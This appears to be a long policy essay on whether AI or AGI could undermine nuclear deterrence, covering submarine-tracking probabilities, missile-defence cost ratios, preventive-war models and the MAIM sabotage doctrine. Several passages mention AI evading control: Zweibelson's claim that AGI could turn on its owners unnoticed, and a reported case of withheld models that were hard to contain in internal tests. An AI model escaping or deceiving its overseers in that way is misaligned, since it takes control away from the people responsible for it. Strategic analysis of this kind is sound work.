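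In March, Senator Jim Banks asked for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days, in a letter his office published as *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). He suggested that the committee investigate whether the United States could detect AI development in secret Chinese data centres, and whether self-improving AI could give one country a lasting lead. In June, an amendment drafted for the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) proposed a separate "AGI Preparedness Initiative" at the Pentagon.

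Official language is a poor guide to how much of this planning concerns AGI. Vincent (2026) explains in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the Pentagon's AI office is now the Super Intelligence Office because President Trump ordered agencies to use that term for AI in general. The new name doesn't mark a technical milestone, and a future budget for "super intelligence" may pay for ordinary office software.

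Government plans are evidence of what officials believe, which any analysis of stability has to consider, but they are much weaker evidence that AGI is coming. Using them to justify studying AGI also risks circular reasoning. Senator Mike Rounds introduced the earlier bill in July 2025, four months after he chaired the hearing where Mitre testified. The testimony may have had nothing to do with the bill. But if analysts study AGI because governments plan for it, and governments plan for it because analysts told them to, neither group's interest is evidence that AGI is coming.

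An analyst can study the plans without assuming that they are right. In the mid-1950s, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was building far more long-range bombers than it was, and the United States expanded its own bomber force in response. A historian can explain that decision without sharing the officials' belief, and an analyst can study the steering committee in the same way.

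### If existing frameworks fail altogether

Zweibelson's *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the Marine Corps University Press, takes the case for including AGI much further. He argues that nobody can contain or manage AGI, by which he means a superintelligence, with conventional strategic thinking, and that policy based on outdated concepts will fail. Nuclear weapons, he says, "do as they are told", while AGI could change its own purpose and turn on its owners without their noticing.

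He expects a new kind of conflict, "phantasmal war", in which AGI attacks a society's shared sense of reality and the losers might never realise there had been a war. In one of his scenarios, 80 per cent of Taiwan's people stop resisting unification with China almost overnight, and nobody can explain why.

It would be hard to find evidence against the idea of phantasmal war, because a society that had already lost one would also show no sign of it. If all existing frameworks failed, analysts could still imagine futures and warn people about them, but they would have no basis for preferring one policy to another.

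However, Zweibelson does recommend sanctions, secrecy and controls on chip exports. He adopts the view of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that a lead of one or two years over China might be enough while three to six months might not. This advice assumes that denying resources to a rival slows it down and that the leader can use the extra time to reduce its own risks. He also thinks that a nuclear power about to lose the race might attack first, which is the logic of preventive war that American planners considered in 1954. His recommendations have little support without these existing frameworks.

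A narrower version of Zweibelson's claim is easier to defend. He separates the contest between humans to build AGI from a later contest between humans and an AGI with its own goals, and allows that conventional thinking may help with the first. An analyst who accepted this could still study the years before AGI with the usual tools. Zweibelson hopes that large computing centres, advanced chips, electricity use and groups of specialised engineers will reveal a secret AGI project, and intelligence agencies can start looking for these signs now.

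## Whether AI could end secure nuclear retaliation, under both approaches

Much of the case for studying AGI depends on whether it could take away a nuclear power's secure second strike. The first country to build AGI might then threaten its rivals without fear of retaliation, but if they could still retaliate, even a huge technological lead would have limits. As James Fearon observes in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, the United States cannot safely invade North Korea, even though it has thousands more nuclear warheads and a vastly larger economy.

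Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed the question in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Lalwani described three ways to undermine a second strike. An attacker could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate, or build missile defences that stopped whatever the rival launched. In practice, an attacker would probably need to combine all three.

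Analysts of near-term systems ask how much AI would improve existing sensors and weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, for example, Horowitz considers drones that constantly watch mobile missile launchers, and software that combines intelligence from many sources fast enough to track the launchers almost in real time. Analysts who include AGI also have to allow for sensors and weapons that nobody has invented yet.

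### Eight submarines

Suppose a country's retaliatory force consists of eight submarines at sea, and an attacker finds and destroys each one with probability *p*. If the eight outcomes are independent, the attacker destroys all eight with probability *p*⁸.

| Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance of destroying all eight | Average number that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 4 |
| 0.9 | 43% | 0.8 |
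| 0.99 | 92% | 0.08 |
| 0.9987 | 99% | 0.01 |

An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of destroying each submarine would still probably fail to destroy the whole fleet. One surviving submarine could be enough to retaliate, since according to Winter-Levy a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

Gradual progress makes little difference at the lower end. Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the chance of destroying all eight from 0.4 per cent to 1.7 per cent. An analyst who expected only that kind of progress could reasonably conclude that the fleet was safe.

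Now suppose AI has a 10 per cent chance of producing a breakthrough that raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.999. The attacker's chance of destroying the fleet is 99 per cent with the breakthrough and still 0.4 per cent without it. The overall chance is therefore about 10 per cent, nearly all of it from the breakthrough. Averaging the two values of *p* first would understate the chance, because their weighted average of 0.55 gives only 0.8 per cent.

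The result depends almost entirely on the chance of a breakthrough, which nobody can measure. If that chance were 1 per cent instead of 10, the result would fall to about 1.4 per cent. The calculation shows why two competent analysts could study the same submarines and disagree by a factor of 25, but a government can't use it to decide how worried to be.

In a real attack, the submarines' fates would be linked. The attacker would probably rely on one sensor network, and a fault or deception that saved one submarine might save them all. Suppose the network has a 90 per cent chance of finding every submarine and a 10 per cent chance of finding none. Each submarine still faces a 90 per cent risk, but the chance of losing all eight is 90 per cent, compared with 43 per cent if their fates were independent.

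Dependence can also help the fleet. If the attacker always had enough working weapons for seven submarines, but only a 20 per cent chance of having enough for the eighth, each submarine would again face a 90 per cent risk, but the chance of losing all eight would be 20 per cent. An estimate of *p* is therefore of limited use without an account of what could make several attacks succeed or fail together. AGI matters here because one invention could endanger every submarine at once.

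### Geist on the limits of tracking

Missile submarines are very hard to find. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy points out that the ocean covers tens of millions of square miles and that seawater blocks radar, so navies rely mainly on sound. Submarines are now so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from many kinds of sensor, but covering the ocean would take an enormous number of sensors, some in waters where the defender could tamper with them. Winter-Levy cites Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable second-strike force for at least 20 years, which is less than half the planned service life of a Columbia-class submarine.

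Edward Geist, co-author of the 2018 RAND study, argues in his book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that more data and better computers would not remove the difficulty. In *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book, Lin (2025) explains that the argument has two parts.

The first concerns unreliable data. A sensor that seems to have detected a submarine might have picked up a recording that the defender is playing to mislead the attacker. To decide which reports to ignore, the attacker needs a theory about which sources are trustworthy. More data may help build that theory, but the defender may have tampered with the new data as well.

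The second part comes from computational complexity, the study of how the work needed for a calculation grows as the problem gets larger. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each contact on a map is either a real target or a false one. Ten contacts allow 1,024 possible combinations, and 50 allow more than a thousand trillion. If a computer had to check every combination, making it a thousand times faster would let it handle only about ten more contacts in the same time. An attacker who has to strike within minutes can't use a calculation that takes years.

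Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, finds the argument important but points out two gaps. The result holds for the worst case, and the situations commanders face may be easier. A computer can also often find a good approximate answer much faster than a perfect one. Winter-Levy, too, hesitates to go as far as Geist in saying that no computer could solve the problem.

The complexity argument probably can't support a firm conclusion that AGI would fail, because an attacker needs to know only the positions of the weapons that could retaliate, not everything on the battlefield. But partial knowledge of those positions is less useful than it would be in a conventional battle. Locating 95 per cent of an enemy's tanks would be a large advantage, but if an attacker located 95 per cent of its missile submarines, the rest could still destroy the attacker's cities.

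Geist's argument about deception is stronger. The defender knows its own forces and can test ways of hiding them on its own simulators, while the attacker must plan without knowing which methods it will face. Geist therefore expects AI to be most useful to the side that is hiding. This holds even if the defender's AI is worse than the attacker's, as long as the attacker cannot learn what the defender has practised.

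Predictions that technology would end concealment also have a poor record. In 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, the head of the US Air Force, expected that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find and target anything moving on the earth's surface. That period is over, and Russia and China still rely on hiding their mobile missile launchers.

### An attack that nobody can rehearse

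Fearon emphasises how many things would have to go right in a disarming strike. The attack would have to reach submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at nearly the same moment. Even if AGI analysed the sensor data perfectly, the attack would depend on thousands of pieces of hardware and the people or machines that ran them. If an operation had 1,000 essential steps and each independently worked 99.9 per cent of the time, all of them would work only about 37 per cent of the time. Backups would improve the odds, but they would also add equipment to build and coordinate.

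Fearon contrasts this with a national air-traffic system, which is also very complex but can be watched and corrected by engineers every day, whereas a disarming strike happens only once. In the submarine example, an attacker who wants a 99 per cent chance of success needs *p* to be about 0.9987. To be 95 per cent confident from trials alone that *p* is that high, the attacker would need about 2,400 trials without a failure.

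A navy can practise tracking enemy submarines, but not sinking them all at once. The US Navy had considerable success at following Soviet submarines during the Cold War, which gave it some evidence of how well it could track them. AGI might produce better simulations of a simultaneous attack, but Fearon replies that nobody would know whether the simulations really were better or just misleading in a new way.

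He also thinks a threatened government would have places to move its weapons. He reports Andrew Lim's suggestion that, if the oceans became transparent, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where an enemy navy could not follow. This would be difficult to carry out, and a lake is much smaller to search than an ocean. But the suggestion shows that analysts who assume the attacker will have better sensors should not also assume the defender's submarines will stay where they are.

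### Mobile launchers and command networks

AI has a better chance against mobile launchers than against submarines. Winter-Levy regards finding the launchers as a classic problem of recognising patterns in large amounts of data, and armed forces already collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can examine. Locating the launchers more precisely would also reduce the number of warheads an attacker needed, because it would have a smaller area to strike.

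The defender's remedies are cheap and need no advanced AI. Lalwani mentions netting over roads and vehicles that imitate launchers. If the defender hid ten real launchers among 90 indistinguishable decoys, the attacker would have to target all 100 vehicles. At three warheads per vehicle, as in one of Geist and Lohn's calculations, that would take 300 warheads instead of 30. Better software could reduce the number by recognising the decoys, but the defender could then make them more convincing.

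Command networks are harder to judge because governments reveal little about them. According to Lalwani, the American NC3 network has more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars and mobile command posts. Some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground. AI would not help much against these bunkers, since the attacker's problem is destroying them, not finding them.

Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten NC3, and the most uncertain. An attacker would probably need lasting access to the network, and the defender might discover the intrusion and treat it as the start of a war. The attacker also couldn't test its software on the real network. Fearon adds that the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. But Winter-Levy acknowledges that a temporary failure could be valuable to an attacker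 that was destroying the weapons at the same time.

Retaliation may not require the command network. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" that may contain the prime minister's instructions for use after the country's destruction, so an attacker who stopped London from sending orders would still have to find the submarines.

### Pimpale's cost-exchange argument

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale, an AI policy researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that a disarming strike has been impractical mainly because the necessary satellites, underwater drones, missiles and interceptors cost too much. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the design and engineering work and so make these systems far cheaper.

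His central idea is the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel a given amount of the other side's spending. Suppose a country can add a nuclear missile for $1 million, and its rival needs a $10 million interceptor to stop it. The rival must spend $10 for every $1 spent on missiles, so it loses the contest. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, the rival spends only 10 cents for every $1, and building more interceptors makes sense.

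The result depends on the last part of that assumption. The table extends Pimpale's example to cases where the missiles get cheaper too, and keeps his simplification that one interceptor stops one missile.

| Case | Interceptor | Missile | Cost of cancelling $1 of missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $10 million | $1 million | $10 |
| Only the interceptor gets cheaper | $100,000 | $1 million | $0.10 |
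| The missile becomes 10 times cheaper as well | $100,000 | $100,000 | $1 |
| Both become 100 times cheaper | $100,000 | $10,000 | $10 |

In general, the interceptor's price has to fall by a factor more than ten times as large as the missile's before defence becomes cheaper than offence. If both countries have the same AI and it helps them equally, the ratio of the two prices does not change. Pimpale recognises this and attributes the danger to a gap between countries, not to AI in general.

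The result also depends on how far costs fall. The example uses a hundredfold reduction, but Pimpale forecasts in the article that AI could cut military hardware costs by a factor of about ten. A tenfold reduction would cut the interceptor's price to $1 million, the same as the missile's, and neither side would have an advantage.

Pimpale examines the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show how such savings might arise. The companies spent 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development, 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales, and the remaining 31 to 51 per cent on production. If AI made research and administration free, their costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require cutting production costs by roughly 70 to 80 per cent.

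Pimpale answers that production costs include engineers' time and the price of components, which partly reflects suppliers' research. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Testing and development account for much of the difference, and manufacturers spread those costs over few units. Large orders would spread them over more units even without AI. The argument makes big savings plausible for some components, but it doesn't establish a hundredfold reduction in the cost of a complete missile defence.

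Decoys could again make interception cost more than the missile. If each missile released ten decoys that the interceptors could not distinguish from the warhead, stopping it would take 11 interceptors. At $100,000 each, they would cost $1.1 million, slightly more than Pimpale's missile, though the missile's owner would also have to pay for the decoys. Winter-Levy says that decoys are often much cheaper than interceptors. He adds that rivals could distort their missile tests to mislead software trained on the results.

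Even so, missile defence could make an imperfect first strike more attractive. In the example of eight submarines, the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one. If its defences could reliably stop everything that one surviving submarine launched, it would need to destroy only seven, and its chance of escaping retaliation would rise from 43 to 81 per cent. For a 99 per cent chance of escaping retaliation, *p* would have to be only about 0.98 instead of 0.9987. Modest improvements in tracking and defence can therefore be more dangerous together than either looks separately.

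However, stopping every warhead from one submarine would be hard. If the submarine launched 200 warheads and the defence stopped 95 per cent, ten would get through. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system, costing about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, that might block North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

Even a perfect missile defence would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other routes. Fearon mentions smuggling and uncrewed underwater vehicles released near ports, and thinks Russian worries about American missile defence contributed to the development of Poseidon. Such weapons would preserve the threat of retaliation, but they might make accidents more likely and leave leaders less time to correct a mistake.

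### What a threatened government might do

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, don't claim to know whether AGI would end secure retaliation. They see reasons to doubt it, since nuclear weapons rely on old, fairly simple technology and are not on a network that an intruder could enter. But AGI might break into the systems that transmit launch orders.

Goldstein and Salib think whether AI could end secure nuclear retaliation matters more than who builds AGI first. If deterrence survives, a country that loses the race can still protect its own territory, although it may lose influence elsewhere. They doubt, for example, that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A country with AGI might therefore win many smaller wars without being able to conquer a nuclear rival.

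If deterrence seems likely to fail, governments may take desperate measures to save it. As far as the public knows, only the president can order an American nuclear launch, so if the government feared that AI-guided drones could assassinate the president, it might give that authority to more people. Other countries might build a "dead hand", a system that launches automatically unless it regularly receives a coded message telling it not to. A weak state might even threaten to damage the world's climate by detonating a hidden nuclear stockpile on its own territory.

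These measures would make an accidental or unauthorised nuclear war more likely. AGI could thus weaken stability even if it never enabled anyone to disarm a rival. Some near-term AI could do the same. If better surveillance led a country to drive its missile launchers faster or let junior officers order a launch, its weapons might be more likely both to survive an attack and to cause a disaster in peacetime.

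### The cryptographic discoveries of December 2026

Fearon is confident in NC3 partly because of isolated networks and encryption. Some communications have to travel by radio, which a rival can intercept, but he expects that clever engineers can make those links impenetrable. They could, for instance, combine strong encryption with printed tables of random codes held by both sender and receiver.

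He wrote that in 2025. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers, and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods.

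Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged the operators of "National Security Systems" to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, describe these as the government's most sensitive classified and military networks. American law counts systems for commanding military forces among them, so the advice presumably applies to NC3. This does not mean that NC3 uses the affected algorithms, or that anybody could read or forge a launch order. In a separate statement the same day, American agencies said the discoveries presented no "immediate and widespread threat".

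Some people with more information have been less reassuring. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing. Prince advised people to assume that the problem affected anything that used RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography. The companies neither confirmed nor denied this assumption in their statement.

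If he is right, the discoveries concern public-key cryptography, which lets two parties set up a secure connection without first sharing a secret. A nuclear force needs this much less than a website does, because a submarine's crew can collect its codes before leaving port, whereas a website deals with strangers. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that no computer, however powerful, can decipher a message scrambled with a random code that is as long as the message and never reused. Neither AGI nor a weakness in RSA would affect that proof.

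Fearon's code tables could therefore remain secure despite the discoveries, provided that the armed forces use them this way and nobody steals them. The tables would keep messages secret, but the receiver would also need a way to detect forgeries, and an enemy could still jam the radio signal. Disconnecting a computer from outside networks also protects it without relying on cryptography, but doesn't protect orders sent out of the building.

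The dead hand that Goldstein and Salib describe would be more vulnerable if it relied on one of the affected methods. A rival who could forge the message that holds back the launch could keep the weapons from firing after a real attack, and a rival who blocked the message might start a nuclear war by accident.

The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later. Old military messages might help a rival understand how a command network behaves and plan an attack, though they would not let it issue a launch order.

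The discoveries are better evidence about how to study AI's effect on strategic stability than about NC3. A 2025 study that considered only known AI abilities could easily have treated the mathematics behind common encryption as fixed. Within about a year, AI had helped show that some of it was not. It was therefore reasonable to worry about breakthroughs that nobody could describe beforehand, even if this one does not affect nuclear weapons.

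But defenders are also responding to the discoveries. The companies reported them to the government, and replacement standards already existed. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, treats the ability to change algorithms as a better measure of readiness than faith in any one of them. DiMolfetta and Dille (2026), in *Post-post-quantum encryption?*, report that Anthropic's separate research on post-quantum encryption does not threaten current systems, but that experts took it as a reason to be able to switch schemes quickly. Changing the equipment on a submarine would probably take longer than updating a website, and a government that learned of such a weakness only from an attack would have had no time to make the change beforehand.

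### Why the estimates differ

Fearon and Pimpale mostly agree about how deterrence works, but they make different assumptions about how fast the leading country could build new weapons, how long its lead would last, and what its rival would do in the meantime.

*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of Pimpale's argument, estimates that a country with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to become able to disarm a rival. It puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. If that lead stayed the same, China would have equally good AI at least 17 months before the American weapons were ready. China's costs would then fall too, and much of the advantage in the cost-exchange example would disappear.

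Pimpale thinks the lead could grow, because AI companies may guard their secrets better and a country with better AI can use it to improve its AI faster. He may be right, though the cryptographic discoveries are weak evidence against his view, since two companies found weaknesses separately. A better test would be whether the gap between American and Chinese models widens as AI takes over more of the research.

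His timetable for AI itself may be too slow. He expected models to complete tasks lasting several days by the early 2030s, but METR's 27-hour horizon is already more than three working days. The comparison is rough because he used a stricter standard of success. But faster software progress would not speed up everything else equally. Pimpale accepts that even an infinitely capable AI would eventually have to wait for people to run physical experiments.

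Building satellites and interceptors also gives a rival time to respond, because it can see them being built. Winter-Levy points out, however, that a rival might not notice if a country used AI to extract more from intelligence it already collected. A narrow program running on existing data could therefore create a more sudden danger than a huge construction project designed by AGI. Analysts who associate surprise only with AGI may miss this.

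Fearon and Geist expect defenders to respond, as they usually have. But the Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter, and Winter-Levy thinks this gave the US Navy an advantage for part of the period from the 1960s to the 1980s. He doubts the Navy ever came close to being able to carry out a complete disarming strike. Pimpale concedes that preserving the ability to retaliate is usually easier than building a defence against retaliation, but he expects the country with better AI to answer each new countermeasure faster than its rival can invent one. Whether he is right depends on the countermeasure, since it may take very advanced AI to distinguish a real launcher from a good decoy made in an ordinary workshop.

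Finally, people disagree about how certain an attacker would have to be. If a failed strike would be 99 times as bad for a leader as a successful one is good, the leader needs more than a 99 per cent chance of success. If it would be only four times as bad, 80 per cent is enough, and *p* in the submarine example has to be only about 0.973. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president might reasonably wonder how anyone could know that, and would have no way to test it.

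Some strategists think complete success is the wrong standard. Winter-Levy explains that the American government has long pursued "damage limitation", which means trying to reduce the harm an enemy could do even if it cannot all be prevented. Most academic specialists doubt this is worth much, because a few surviving warheads would still be catastrophic. If an attacker had a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of eight submarines, these specialists would emphasise the 57 per cent chance that at least one survives, while supporters of damage limitation would emphasise that the attack would destroy nine-tenths of the fleet on average.

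That difference would matter most to a leader who already believed war was coming. A strike that destroyed seven of eight submarines would be an appalling gamble in peacetime, but in a crisis the leader might compare it with waiting to be hit by all eight. Fearon thinks a premeditated attempt to disarm a rival is unlikely, and that the greater risk comes from reciprocal fear, as Schelling described it, during an intense crisis or the early stages of a war.

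## Preventive attack and the effect of beliefs about AGI

Schelling's reciprocal fear concerns weapons that both sides already have. A government might also attack before its rival has built anything new, because it expects the rival's AI to leave it helpless in a few years. An analyst who studies only existing systems would have no reason to look for this kind of preventive attack.

States and individuals have considered preventive attacks before. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes to stop the Soviet Union's rise, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, so a theory of preventive war must also explain why states hold back.

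### The power-shift model

War destroys things that both sides value, so two rational governments should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon gives two main reasons why they may fail. They may hide how strong or determined they are, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. He illustrates the problem of trust with two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight. But each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and no sheriff can stop them. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both reasons to superintelligence and treats the problem of trust as the more serious.

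In a preventive war, the rising state would like to promise its rival generous treatment in return for peace, but the rival cannot trust that promise because the rising state will have reason to break it once it is stronger. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that a sufficiently large and rapid shift in power can cause a war for this reason even when neither side has any secrets.

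Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 a year. Each values control next year at *d* times control this year, so permanent control is worth 1/(1 − *d*). One state is declining. It would win a war now with probability *p*, but from next year with probability *p* − *D*. The winner keeps everything, and the declining state suffers a one-time loss of *c* from a war.

Fighting now is worth *p*/(1 − *d*) − *c*. If the declining state waits, it can get at most the whole stake this year, worth 1. After that, the rising state needs to offer only what the declining state could gain by fighting from its weaker position. Waiting is therefore worth at most

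1 + *d*[(*p* − *D*)/(1 − *d*) − *c*].

The state attacks if fighting now is worth more. Multiplying both values by 1 − *d* gives

*p* − (1 − *d*)*c* > (1 − *d*) + *d*(*p* − *D*) − *d*(1 − *d*)*c*,

which simplifies to

*dD* > (1 − *d*)(1 − *p* + (1 − *d*)*c*).

The table uses *d* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.5, so that permanent control is worth 10.

| Cost of war | Shift in power above which attacking pays |
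|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 1.17, which is impossible |

At a cost of 1, a state with an even chance of winning today would attack if it expected its chance to fall below about 43 per cent. At a cost of 100, no expected fall would be large enough to make it attack, because a probability cannot fall by more than 1.

The formula overstates the appeal of war when costs are high, because it assumes that the weakened state would fight next year even if giving in were better. If that state can give in and keep nothing, attacking is never worthwhile once the cost reaches 4. Powell also lets the rising state promise more, up to everything except what it could gain by fighting. If war also costs the rising state 1, the shift then has to exceed about 0.27 instead of 0.07.

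A loss of 100 is a reasonable stand-in for nuclear retaliation, so the result depends heavily on whether the rival can still retaliate at the time of the attack. A government that expects AGI to give its rival a perfect missile defence in five years would still face the rival's missiles if it attacked today. It would attack only if it considered helplessness even worse than nuclear war. With these numbers, and assuming that a war would remove the danger, it would have to put the loss from helplessness above about 107. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that some people did reason this way during the Cold War and expressed it in the slogan "Better dead than Red".

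### When sabotage is cheap

A government that rules out war may still consider sabotage. Suppose the declining state holds half the stake and expects to lose it all next year. Its half is worth 5 if kept permanently and 0.5 if kept only for this year. A sabotage operation that works half the time, with a loss of 0.5 per attempt, brings an average net gain of 1.75. If war would mean a loss of 100, the operation is still worthwhile as long as its chance of starting one is below 1.75 per cent.

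Nuclear retaliation could therefore deter an invasion without deterring sabotage. The total risk also grows with each operation. Ten operations, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war, would together have nearly a 10 per cent chance of starting one.

The benefit depends on how long the sabotage delays the rival's AI. If success delayed it by only one year, the benefit would be 0.45, and the operation would not be worthwhile even if it were certain to work and carried no risk.

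### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

MAIM is meant to turn the temptation to sabotage rival AI projects into a source of stability. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that a superintelligence would threaten other states whether or not its owner kept control of it. They expect rival governments to understand this, and they think large AI projects are much easier to sabotage than to protect. Each state should therefore expect any bid it makes for dominance to be sabotaged, and so hold back.

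The main activity that *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes to deter is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. Its example is 10,000 copies of an AI system that does this research, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year.

A state that wanted to stop a rival's project could escalate in steps:

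1. spy on the developers' messages, devices and buildings
2. secretly degrade the training of a model, or make its chips fail more often
3. openly attack data centres or their power plants with cyberweapons
4. attack the same targets physically
5. threaten or attack targets that have nothing to do with AI

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary. They want governments to explain these steps to each other in advance, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections. They also want an understanding that nobody will fortify data centres, much as the superpowers agreed in a 1972 treaty to limit their missile defences. Burying a large data centre would in any case take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees.

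In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible. He says neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. In an earlier essay, he and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, argued that MAIM might not deter anyone, because a state that gives up its project loses it for certain, while a state that continues loses it only if the sabotage works.

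Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM can be useful even if a rival keeps going. The rival would have to spend money on protection, and might choose less dangerous research methods to avoid provoking an attack. This is plausible, but weaker than the claim that no state would dare to bid for dominance.

### Whether rivals can see each other's progress

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that governments would often misjudge how close a rival was to superintelligence. They can track chips and data centres, but progress may come from better algorithms. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Governments would have to watch many laboratories, and a breakthrough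 might come faster than spies could report it. Spying can itself raise tensions, because an agent who checks on a rival's research could also be stealing it.

A government might see a rival buying advanced chips for a national cloud service and sabotage a harmless project, or it might overlook a real bid for dominance. Fear of overlooking a real bid makes needless sabotage more likely. If a government thinks that missing a real bid would be 99 times as bad as attacking a harmless project, it will consider an attack justified when it puts the chance of a real bid at just over 1 per cent. If such estimates were accurate, nearly 99 of every 100 attacks made at that threshold would hit harmless projects.

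Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence has this problem, and that MAIM at least recommends inspections. They are right that the race creates the uncertainty, but a doctrine that makes sabotage the normal response would also make it easier for a government to act on a mistaken suspicion, especially before inspections begin.

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. A foreign analyst who judged the companies by their public models would have underestimated both. Counting their chips would not have corrected the error, because the same chips can train a model for release or one kept inside the company.

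The companies did not keep the secret completely, and a foreign intelligence service may well know more than Axios does. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most laboratories as remarkably lax. But a service that knows a stronger model exists may still not know whether the model could design a weapon or run an AI laboratory by itself.

Outsiders also cannot easily tell why a company is withholding a model. According to Axios, many employees of the two companies no longer believe that the strongest models can be released safely. A company that withholds a dangerous model for safety looks much like one that is helping its government build a secret advantage, so a US company's caution could alarm Chinese officials.

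A government may be unable to correct a rival's mistake even if it wants to. Fearon describes how Russian leaders in 1904 were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave his country a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Japan could not explain why its chances were better than Russia believed without revealing plans that depended on secrecy. A state with a powerful AI cyberweapon would have the same problem, because demonstrating the weapon would show the rival which flaws to repair.

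### Where the threshold lies

Mazarr sees no obvious point at which a government should attack. David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, argues that a recursion might produce a superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, according to most projections, it would take months to years. They agree that "AGI" would be useless as a threshold, but consider a recursion specific enough. They add that if a recursion came too late to be a useful warning, inspections would allow governments to agree on an earlier threshold.

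They add that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could lead to a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. Laws also often depend on vague words such as "reasonable".

These comparisons are limited because everyone would notice if the American power grid failed, while an AI company can automate its research gradually and in private. If METR's estimate of a possible doubling in the pace of progress at Anthropic is right, AI is already speeding up research there, but people still take part, so the company has not crossed the proposed threshold. Two governments might disagree for months about whether it had. A court can decide what is reasonable when people disagree, but no court could settle this dispute before one side acted.

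### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Mazarr argues that MAD kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first at all times. Two other critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, point out that the victim of sabotage, unlike the victim of a nuclear attack, might not know who was responsible.

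Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they meant the comparison only as a teaching aid. They argue that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, and that a state can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and hope it will delay dangerous projects for some years while governments arrange something more stable.

This answers the complaint that MAIM fails to meet the conditions for MAD, but it doesn't show that MAIM would be stable. Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, whereas the United States and China both have them. A standing threat to sabotage each other's laboratories would put both countries under pressure to strike first, so it seems to be a form of instability, though perhaps a milder one than an uncontrolled race.

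### How a false belief can cause a real attack

In the power-shift model, the declining state acts on a forecast of the shift *D*, and the forecast may be wrong. Suppose a war would mean a loss of 1, and a leader thinks AGI will either leave the country helpless next year or change nothing. The leader would attack if the chance of helplessness seemed greater than one in six. A leader who thought AGI was probably hype could therefore still choose war if the expected loss from fighting were small enough.

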